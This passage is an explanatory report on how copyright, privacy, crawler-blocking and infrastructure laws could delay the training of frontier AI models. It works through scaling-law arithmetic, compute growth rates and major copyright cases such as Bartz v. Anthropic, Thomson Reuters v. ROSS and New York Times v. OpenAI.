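# How laws on data, compute and deployment could slow the training of frontier AI models

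## What it means for a law to slow AI training

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building one takes very large amounts of data, many specialized chips, electricity, money, and permission to operate. Governments regulate all of these. Copyright and privacy law restrict data, planning rules restrict data centers, export controls restrict chips, and newer AI statutes impose duties on developers.

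People disagree about whether laws on data, compute and deployment change how fast AI advances, partly because they use the word "slow" loosely. A law can cost a company a lot of money without delaying its next model. It can also delay one company without delaying the frontier, if a competitor reaches the same point on time. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how developers train models and a little arithmetic.

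### How developers make a frontier model

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text or other data, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats pretraining as the core of modern AI. He thinks most other techniques make use of intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

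In post-training, developers train the resulting predictor further on examples, on human or AI feedback, and on tasks whose answers they can check. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants through RL. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 in this order, with an RL stage designed to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps.

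For both stages, researchers also run many smaller training jobs as experiments to find out which changes to the data or the method are worth using at full size. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) distinguishes training compute, which goes into the model itself, from experimental compute, which goes into finding algorithms that use training compute more efficiently. A law that caps the size of a single training run does not restrict the experiments, whereas a law that keeps a data center from opening reduces the compute available for both.

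The stages also need different kinds of data. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens of text. RL can use problems with known answers, so a rule about scraping websites affects it much less.

### Compute, data and loss

Developers estimate the compute for a pretraining run with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, counted in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues credit the approximation to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and others, and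 report that it was within about 10 percent of a detailed count for six model sizes.

The language model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest known training run on the list kept by the research group Epoch AI, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 850 times as much.

What a developer gets for the compute is lower loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the token that actually came. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted this formula to the results:

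L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets its size, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from having only D tokens, with B and β playing the same two roles for data.

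The first published constants were inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the curve. They traced the error to rounding and to a fitting program that stopped too early. Their constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The old constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should have about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20. The lower figure matches Chinchilla's own ratio and the results of the other two methods in the original paper.

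For Chinchilla the corrected formula gives 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08, or a loss of about 1.97. Now suppose a law takes away half of the data. The data term rises from 0.075 to 0.097, and the developer can win that back with a model about 2.4 times as large, at a cost of some 22 percent more compute. That is annoying but affordable. With only a quarter of the data, the same loss takes a model 15 times as large and nearly four times the compute. With a tenth of the data no model is large enough, since the missing tokens add more loss than unlimited parameters could remove. So compute can stand in for data up to a point, and past that point it can't. (The formula assumes that the model sees each token once, and it leaves out any improvement in method.)

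Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best way to use more compute is to increase model size (N) and training data (D) in equal proportion, so four times the compute calls for about twice the data.

Both formulas are still in standard use, for instance in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026). But the loss formula is only an empirical fit, and its constants are specific to one training recipe. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified version with lower error on most of its tests. If N and D grow steadily, the formula predicts that loss will fall by less each year. Yet *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Either the inputs jumped or the recipe improved, and a law that restricts inputs would not directly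 limit improvements to the recipe.

### Four conditions for a delay

A law delays the frontier only if four things are true at once:

1. Coverage: the law applies to the activity, in the place where the developer carries it out.
2. Scarcity: it removes an input to training, or raises the price of one by enough to notice.
3. No way around: the developer cannot cheaply replace the input or move the work.
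4. No rival: nobody outside the law's reach gets to the same capability just as soon.

A law is a binding constraint, meaning it changes what a developer does, if it meets the coverage and scarcity conditions and the developer has no way around it. The rival condition determines whether the law has a noticeable effect beyond that developer.

Suppose a regulator fines a developer $20 million for training on records it had no right to use, and the developer's training budget is $1 billion. The law clearly covers the activity, but the fine is only 2 percent of the budget. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and a budget growing at that rate increases by 2 percent in about six days. The developer would pay the fine and continue training, so the scarcity condition fails. The condition could be met if the regulator could also order the developer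 to stop using the records or delete the model, because such an order would take away something the developer needs.

In a second invented case, a developer needs a large new data center for its next model, but only one site has enough power and the local authority refuses the permit. Coverage and scarcity both hold, and the developer can't relocate because no other site has the power. Unless it can get the compute another way, it has to wait until another site has enough power and then build there. Epoch AI estimates that construction alone takes about two years for a one-gigawatt site.

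The developer probably has other options, though. It could spread the run over several smaller data centers, train for longer on the chips it has, or rent compute. Epoch AI notes that a lot of the world's AI compute is not held by the top developers, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have had the revenue and funding to expand their own compute faster than the world total. The developer could also get more out of post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

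Developers can also get around limits on compute with better algorithms, and recent evidence suggests these can make up for much of the lost compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent progress to algorithms but still called compute an essential foundation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. The figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, though a reply there adds that the very largest Claude models may have used more. Even so, some leading models needed less than a fifth of the compute of the largest known run. Losing a data center would therefore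 set a developer back, but probably by less than the number of lost chips suggests.

Caputo (2025) made an early legal version of this argument in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. He argued that laws that track the scale of pretraining become less effective once developers find other ways to improve capabilities. He based this partly on reports that gains from pretraining were slowing, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than ever. His argument still holds because it only requires that other ways exist.

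A law that slows the leading developer delays the frontier only until a rival outside the law catches up. If a refused permit delays the leader by 18 months, but a competitor with its own site was four months behind, the frontier moves back by only four months. The delay to the world is therefore either the leader's own delay or its lead over the nearest developer outside the law, whichever is shorter. For a national law, that developer may be in another country. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that developers without access to newer chips could match a once-leading model two to three years later, as long as algorithmic advances remained widely available. On that estimate, a country that halted all its own training while its rivals had only older chips would delay any given capability by two or three years at most. The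 estimate assumes that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight or nine months. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten the gap, and secrecy about algorithms would lengthen it.

### One-off delay and slower growth

If a law passes all four tests, how long it delays training depends on whether it lowers the level of compute or its rate of growth.

A law causes a one-off delay if it sets developers back by a fixed amount of time. For example, suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows fourfold every year, which means it doubles every six months. If a law suddenly halves the compute developers can get, and growth then continues at the same rate, they will reach each later milestone six months late.

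A law could instead leave today's compute alone but slow its growth from fourfold to threefold a year. A 64-fold increase would then take about 3.8 years (the logarithm of 64 divided by the logarithm of 3) instead of three (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). The delay is a little over nine months at that point, doubles by the time compute has grown 4,096-fold, and keeps increasing. After about two years, it exceeds the delay from the sudden halving.

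Fourfold is a round number for illustration. In its latest figures, updated on November 5, 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. For AI models of all kinds, Epoch AI estimates growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Delay if compute halves once | Time to a 64-fold increase |
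|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 3.8 years |
| 4-fold | 6.0 months | 3.0 years |
| 5-fold | 5.2 months | 2.6 years |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 2.3 years |

The faster the field moves, the less time a given loss of compute costs.

A permanent law can cause a one-off delay without slowing the growth of training compute. Under a permanent tax that doubles the price of compute, a given budget always buys half as much as it would have without the tax. But if budgets keep growing at the old rate, so does compute, and the total delay is six months, the time compute takes to double. To slow growth, a law has to push compute further below what it would have been each year, as a fixed yearly allowance of new power for data centers would.

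The two kinds of delay also differ in size when measured by capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tracks the time horizon of AI models, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons had been doubling every 218 days. At that pace, month-long tasks were about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. Halving the horizon at the start would add one doubling, about 0.6 years. Making each doubling take twice as long would add another 4.8 years. Horizons have grown faster since then, which shortens both delays, but with eight doublings to go, doubling the time each one takes would still add eight times as much delay as halving the horizon.

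All of this counts only compute, but algorithms improve too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times more efficient each year. If compute also grows fourfold, effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and losing half of the chips for training delays progress by about three months instead of six. The delay may be longer if the law also reduces the compute available for experiments that lead to better algorithms. In their model, where experimental compute alone drives algorithmic progress, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of capability. It is unclear how far that would hold once AI systems do much of the research. McCandlish expects such systems to speed up progress even if training runs stay the same size.

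Growth in training compute may also slow without any law. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, a limit that frontier developers should reach around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the top developers cannot increase their share of the total forever. If progress slows in 2028, a law passed in 2026 will be one of several possible causes.

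### Purpose, and what exactly slows down

Most laws that affect AI training have another purpose, such as protecting authors, patients or the power grid. A law that slows AI development only as a side effect is an incidental limit. A deliberate limit is a law meant to slow or stop the development of more capable AI.

A law's purpose is a poor guide to how much it slows training. A zoning board could delay a frontier model by a year without intending to affect AI at all. Purpose matters more for how a law is drafted. A privacy statute achieves its aim if developers leave out private records and train on other data, but the same substitution would defeat a law meant to slow training, so the text of that law has to anticipate it.

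Defining a slowdown in AI training is hard even for people who know the technology well. Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits on pretraining loss, and that each developer not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. This would be voluntary, but a law could require it. Kaplan, who supports shared measures, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning (RL) stage at all. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two weaknesses in the limit: developers would have a reason to push RL harder, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

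A law can also slow the use of AI without slowing its training. If a country bans a model from hospitals, or a developer holds back a release there because of legal risk, people in that country benefit less from AI, but the developer's next training run still goes ahead on schedule. Restrictions on sale do not normally stop a developer from using a model internally, including for research into the next one. Use can also lag for reasons other than law. Caputo observed in early 2025 that models had spread slowly through the economy and had fallen short of expectations in many practical applications.

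Restrictions on the use of AI models affect training mainly through developers' finances. Revenue and investment pay for the chips, so losing a large market could shrink later training runs. The effect depends on how much of the developer's income came from that market and on whether investors make up the difference.

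## Copyright law and the use of protected works for training

Copyright gives an original work's author, or whoever has bought the rights, control over who may copy it. Training a model involves a lot of copying, because the developer downloads text, stores it, cleans it and feeds it to the model. Somebody holds rights in most of the books, news articles and software code that developers want, so copyright law easily meets the coverage condition. The lawsuits are about whether an exception excuses the copying, and what a court should order if none does.

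### The four fair use factors

The main American exception is fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Judges weigh four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. Purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use is commercial, and whether it is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of standing in for the original.
2. Nature of the work. Copying a factual work is easier to excuse than copying a novel.
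3. Amount copied. Judges compare what the defendant took with the whole work, and with what the purpose required.
4. Effect on the market. This covers lost sales of the work, and also lost income from markets the owner might reasonably enter, such as film rights.

Courts have no formula for combining the four fair use factors, though the first and fourth usually decide the case. When the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, heard an AI training case in June 2026, the judges spent much of the argument on whether the use was transformative and whether the product replaced the original, according to *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026).

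Fair use is a defense, so the developer has to prove it. The developer owes nothing if the defense succeeds but may owe a great deal if it fails.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on language models trained on books. Both sided with the developers on training, but for quite different reasons.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors sued the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, kept them in a permanent library, and chose some for training. Later it also bought print books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Judge William Alsup treated these as separate uses. He found that training was highly transformative and a fair use, since the model learned from the books to produce different text.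 He found the scanning fair too, because each digital copy replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. But he held that fair use did not excuse the pirated library, and he let that claim proceed toward trial.

The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, so Alsup did not have to decide a case involving infringing outputs. His ruling also doesn't bind other courts. Still, it shows how little a copyright defeat can restrict training, because it left Anthropic a lawful way to get the same books. If buying and scanning a book costs $20 (an invented figure), seven million books would cost $140 million. The expense and delay would inconvenience a frontier developer but would not be a binding constraint.

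In the second case, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models, which Meta had also trained on books from pirate libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that there was "no disputing" that such training is transformative as a matter of fact. But he put more weight on the fourth factor, under which he considered three kinds of market harm.

In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria considered three ways that training Llama on the authors' books could harm the market for them. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but the authors' own expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. The second was that authors lose the fees they could charge for training licences. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an author has a right to the fee only if the training was unlawful. The third was market dilution. A model trained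 on spy novels can help people produce so many new ones that those written by humans sell less, even if no new book copies an old one. Chhabria thought this argument could often win, but these authors had offered almost no evidence for it, so he ruled for Meta. The ruling applies only to the thirteen authors who sued, and Chhabria stressed that he had not found Meta's training lawful in general.

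Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagree about whether market dilution, meaning competition from generated text that does not copy an author's work, should count against fair use. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competitors and which authors have no right to object to. Chhabria found the comparison poor because schoolchildren could not flood a market. The statute supports Chhabria's view, since the fourth fair use factor is the effect of the use on the market, and Congress did not limit it to sales lost to copies. The US Copyright Office took a view similar to his in May 2025. But copyright has never protected authors from rivals who borrow only ideas and style, and counting dilution comes close to giving them that protection. If appeals courts accept the dilution argument, the risk to developers would be greatest when they train on novels,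 news and music, and small for works such as chemistry papers, which people do not read for the prose.

Chhabria also thought it ridiculous to claim that rulings against developers would stop the technology. He reasoned that companies expecting to earn billions or trillions of dollars from their models would find a way to pay for the works they need. He is probably right about the richest developers, and most of the evidence below supports this view.

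### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

ROSS Intelligence was a startup whose search engine answered lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to teach the system which passages answer which questions. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages, which the writers graded from great to irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at the research service Westlaw write for each opinion.

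Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS Intelligence in 2020. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting in the District of Delaware, largely refused to decide the case without a trial. After studying the material more closely, he revised his ruling and in February 2025 found against ROSS on 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit upheld that result on September 29, 2026. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), was the first decision by a US appeals court on copyright and AI training.

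The consultant Brinsa (2026) goes through the court's reasoning factor by factor in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. ROSS argued that its customers saw only public court opinions, never the headnotes. The judges allowed that training was arguably a slightly different use. But Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find the law, and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same purpose, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best." ROSS also compared itself to software companies whose copying courts had excused as necessary to make programs work together. The court answered that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying," and that ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions but chose headnotes for speed.

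The second factor slightly favored ROSS because headnotes are largely factual. On the third, by Brinsa's account, ROSS argued that it had used only 0.08 percent of the 28 million headnotes on Westlaw. That is about 22,000 headnotes, ten times the number on which the courts ruled. The judges rejected this argument because each headnote is a complete work and ROSS had taken more than it needed. In the lower court, by contrast, Bibas had decided both factors in ROSS's favor, according to *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, by the law firm Jenner & Block.

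The fourth factor favored Thomson Reuters because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw and some law firms had switched. Bibas also counted harm to a possible market for licensing headnotes as training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. Four months later, Chhabria dismissed this kind of harm as circular.

The ruling is narrower than some coverage suggests. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes the facts correctly, but its headline suggests a general rule. Montgomery-Reeves stated that ROSS's system, which wrote no text, was not generative AI, and called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case."

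Even so, lawyers expect litigants to try out the court's reasoning in the pending AI cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, holds that the ruling should worry generative AI defendants (Madigan, 2026, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance takes the opposite view in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), objecting above all to the court's handling of merger, the principle that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Neither group is neutral, since both filed briefs in the case, the Copyright Alliance for Thomson Reuters and Authors Alliance for ROSS, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's docket page, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*.

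The attention to what the finished product is for is the part most likely to carry over. It weakens the position of a developer who trains on a competitor's product to build the same product. A general-purpose model is harder to judge, because people use it for poems, tax questions and debugging. The remark about necessity also creates a problem for developers. Insisting that they cannot do without protected works strengthens their justification for copying them, but it also strengthens the publishers' claim that the works have a market value as training data.

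Brinsa also notes that ROSS shut down its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. Copyright litigation therefore ended one AI company's work five years before the appeal was decided and without a court order, though frontier developers can afford to defend such lawsuits.

### New York Times v. OpenAI

The case that matters most for frontier models is the one the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other news publishers have since brought claims alongside it. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not genuinely disputed. As of November 2, 2026, the court had not ruled on those requests, and 10.8 million works were at stake, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

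OpenAI argues that training is a form of analysis, in which developers copy articles so that a model can extract patterns of language from them, and nobody reads the copies. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, calls this one of the most clearly transformative uses a court has ever evaluated. Several of OpenAI's supporters also argue against market dilution as a legal theory. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's reproduction of articles as a rare failure that the Times provoked with contrived prompts. On October 30, OpenAI published excerpts it had chosen from 20 filings that support fair use, including filings by librarians, law professors, investors and the US government. Rijo points out that the post mentions no brief supporting the publishers.

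The publishers reply that OpenAI copied millions of articles to build a commercial product that competes for the same readers. The Times filed with its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 repeating long passages of its journalism nearly word for word. A person who gets the article, or a close summary, from a chatbot has less reason to subscribe or to visit the site, where the Times earns money from advertising. The publishers answer Chhabria's point about circular harm by noting that OpenAI has paid other news organizations for their archives, so a market for such licences already exists and free copying undercuts it. They also argue that reporting is expensive, and that if they lose this income there will be less reporting for people to read or for models to learn from.

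The government's support helps OpenAI, but judges do not have to follow it. In September 2026, ROSS pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement on AI. Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support the fair use defense, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and ROSS lost later that month.

A split result is quite possible. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It argues that training the models was likely fair use, but that ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers likely is not. If the judge agrees, OpenAI would have to change its search features but could continue training as before.

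### Damages, settlements, licences and orders to stop

Suppose a developer does lose on training. What happens to its models depends on the remedy:

- Damages compensate the owner for past copying. The developer pays and keeps the model.
- A settlement is a private bargain, usually money in exchange for dropping the claims.
- Licence fees pay for future use, and may come due every year or for every new model.
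- An injunction, or an order to destroy infringing material, can take a model out of use.

Only an injunction or a destruction order stops a model directly. The others work through the developer's budget.

Bartz ended in the largest copyright settlement on record. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,100 for each of about 482,000 works, in instalments over about two years. Judge Alsup gave the deal preliminary approval that month. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The settlement gave it no licence for future training. Also in September 2025, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors.

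The Times case could cost far more. US law lets a copyright owner choose statutory damages, which require no proof of actual loss. The judge or jury sets the amount for each work within a range. The table applies four possible rates to all 10.8 million works and compares the totals with the roughly $410 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent on capital projects in 2025, much of it for AI data centers.

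| Rate per work | What the rate is | Total | Share of $410 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750 | Ordinary statutory minimum | $8.1 billion | 2% |
| $3,000 | Roughly the Bartz rate | $32.4 billion | 8% |
| $30,000 | Maximum without wilful infringement | $324 billion | 79% |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $1.62 trillion | 395% |

The damages in the bottom row would bankrupt almost anyone, but the plaintiffs are very unlikely to win them. They would have to show that OpenAI infringed wilfully, meaning that it knew its copying was unlawful or recklessly ignored the risk. That is hard to show when two federal judges have since called such training transformative and the government supports the defense. Even for wilful infringement, $150,000 is the maximum, and a court can reduce an award that is wildly out of proportion to the harm. Anthropic settled for 2 percent of the maximum,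 even though it had taken its books from pirate sites, which looks worse than scraping news pages.

The registration rules could bring the total below even the figure in the top row. An owner can normally claim statutory damages only for a work that it registered with the Copyright Office before the infringement began or within three months of publication. In Bartz, similar conditions and the removal of duplicates reduced more than seven million pirated copies to about 482,000 works. The reduction should be smaller for the publishers because they chose which works to assert. However, until 2024 the Copyright Office had no convenient way to register a constantly changing news site.

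The minimum damages also depend on what counts as one work. The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work. If a court counted each 100-article newspaper issue as one work, 10.8 million articles would become 108,000 works, and the minimum would fall to $81 million. The publishers can answer that they put their articles online one at a time.

If the defendants did have to pay $32.4 billion, the sum would be about a third of the roughly $102 billion profit that Microsoft, OpenAI's co-defendant, made in its fiscal year 2025. OpenAI has no such profits. It reportedly told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, or something like $120 billion a year. If it paid the whole sum out of one year's compute budget, it would lose 27 percent of that year's compute. With budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for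 training costs, that would be a one-off delay of about three months for OpenAI. The delay to the frontier would be shorter if a competitor was close behind.

Licence fees, by contrast, recur. At a hypothetical price of $100 per article per year, the same 10.8 million works would cost $1.08 billion annually. The leading developers could pay that for years, but a university or small startup could not, so a general duty to pay for licences might well protect those developers from new competitors.

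### How likely is an order to destroy a model?

In its complaint, The New York Times asked the court to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporates its works. Courts may order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles that can be used to make them, but they don't have to. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in eBay v. MercExchange, an owner seeking a permanent injunction has had to show that it suffers lasting harm that money cannot repair, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order would not damage the public interest.

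Publishers would struggle to persuade a court to order a model withdrawn. They sell licences, which suggests that money is an adequate remedy. A model also draws on a huge number of sources besides the plaintiffs' articles, and many people outside the dispute depend on it. A judge could choose a milder remedy, such as filters that stop the model from repeating articles, an ongoing royalty, or a deadline for retraining.

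As rough guesses, the publishers have a 40 percent chance of defeating fair use for training itself. If they do, there is perhaps a 10 percent chance that the court orders a model destroyed, and then a 50 percent chance that the order survives appeal while anyone still uses the model. Together, these guesses give a 2 percent chance that a court order destroys a model still in use. Doubling all three would give 16 percent.

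Developers can replace a model before a copyright lawsuit over it is decided. The New York Times's complaint against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, was about GPT-4 and earlier models. OpenAI has since replaced those models, so destroying GPT-4 now would not slow frontier training. To slow it, a court order would have to cover newer models trained on the same articles, or forbid using the articles in future training runs.

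If that happened, the developer would have to retrain. Epoch AI puts the longest economical training run at about nine months, so retraining once should delay a developer by less than that, plus the time to clean the data. The new model might be worse, depending on how much the missing works contributed. A later section discusses experiments on this question. An emergency order while the case is pending would do much more harm because the developer would have had no time to prepare, but the Times litigation has run for three years without one.

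### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has no general fair use doctrine, but a 2019 directive contains an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose and keep the copies for as long as the analysis requires. Commercial developers cannot rely on the exception if the copyright owner has opted out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Research organizations mining for scientific purposes do not have to respect the opt-out.

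An American developer learns whether it was allowed to copy a work only years after doing so. A European developer knows roughly what it may copy, but it can't use any work whose owner objects. If enough owners object, the exception could make training data scarce. The next section covers how many have objected and whether crawlers obey them.

German courts have applied the text and data mining exception to assembling a dataset, but not to a model that reproduces works from its training data. In December 2025 the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles datasets of images with captions. It found that the exception covered LAION's copying, and that an objection written in ordinary prose in a website's terms was not machine-readable in 2021.

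A month earlier, the Munich Regional Court had ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT print the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court concluded that the models contained copies of the lyrics. The judges reasoned that the exception allows copying for analysis but does not cover a lasting copy inside the finished model. They ordered OpenAI to stop, held it liable for damages and refused it a six-month grace period, though OpenAI could still appeal.

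That order is the closest any of these courts has come to stopping a model, but it concerned only nine songs in one country. As far as users can tell, OpenAI could comply by blocking the lyrics in the model's output. A strict reading would also require removing them from the model, which nobody can do cheaply and reliably. A similar order for millions of works would therefore be far more serious, and GEMA's success gives other collecting societies a reason to ask for one.

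The High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in Getty Images v. Stability AI, also in November 2025. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI of training the image generator Stable Diffusion on its pictures. It dropped the training claim during the trial because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. It still argued that the model was itself an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled that Stable Diffusion is not a copy of the pictures because it does not store them. Getty won only a narrow trademark point about its watermarks, but received permission to appeal on the copyright question.

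The Munich and London rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the Munich case, the model reproduced lyrics word for word, whereas in London, Getty accepted that the model did not store its images. If a model counts as a copy, a copyright owner can sue wherever a company offers it, even if it was trained elsewhere. The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle whether it does for all member states. A Hungarian court gave it the first opportunity in 2025 by referring Like Company v. Google, a publisher's dispute over chatbot answers. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether training involves a legally relevant act of copying and whether the data-mining exception covers it.

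### Japan, and whether training could move

Japan is more permissive. Since 2019 its Copyright Act has allowed people to use works for data analysis, and for other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the works express. The exception covers commercial training, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. It does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests or, according to 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, where training is meant to reproduce the expression in particular works. Singapore also has an exception for computational analysis, which contracts cannot override.

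Copyright is territorial, so a developer can in principle copy works and train its models in a country with more permissive laws. The Getty case shows that this can work, whatever Stability's reasons for training abroad. But moving does not remove liability for past copying or for a model that reproduces lyrics for users in Munich. The EU also expects developers who sell general-purpose models there to respect opt-outs wherever they train, a duty that a later section covers.

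Moving training to another country is slow unless the developer can rent enough capacity there, because a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. For an American developer facing a lawsuit, paying is nearly always easier than leaving. The threat to leave still matters in negotiations, because no developer would pay more for licences than it would cost to move training to Japan. This limits how much copyright can add to the cost of a frontier model.

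## Websites and people who refuse: crawler blocks, contracts and privacy law

Website owners can try to block developers from copying their pages, as well as sue for copyright infringement afterward. People whose posts or names appear on a page may have privacy rights in it even if somebody else owns the copyright. If enough owners and individuals refused to let their data be used, and developers had to obey, data could become scarce without any court ruling on fair use.

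### Four ways to refuse a crawler

Developers gather web text with crawlers, programs that follow links and download the pages they find. The easiest way to refuse is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states what crawlers may collect. Two lines in the file can exclude GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, from the whole site. The file does not block crawlers, so it works only if the crawler's operator chooses to obey it.

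Terms of service are the written conditions for using a site. They can make finer distinctions than robots.txt, such as allowing academic research but forbidding commercial training, but most crawlers never read them. A site can also set its server to reject requests from known crawler names and internet addresses, though crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers may still get through. An owner can also put the material behind a login and sell access.

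| Method | Legal force in the United States | Legal force in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | None by itself | Can count as an opt-out from data mining |
| Terms of service | A contract, if the crawler's operator agreed to it | A contract on the same condition; can count as an opt-out if machine-readable |
| Technical blocking | Breaking through it may violate copyright or anti-hacking law | Similar |
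| Paid access | The buyer must keep to the contract | The same, and the data-mining exception requires lawful access |

American courts have been reluctant to make a site's wishes legally binding. Ziff Davis, a publisher suing OpenAI, argued that ignoring robots.txt bypasses an access control, which copyright law forbids. The New York judge rejected this in December 2025 and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Attempts to enforce terms of service have had mixed results. In 2022 a federal judge held that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping profiles. In January 2024 another judge ruled against Meta because its terms did not cover a firm that scraped public pages without logging in. A few months later Judge Alsup, who later decided Bartz, dismissed a similar suit by X. In his view, a platform can't use its terms to give itself a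 private copyright in its users' posts.

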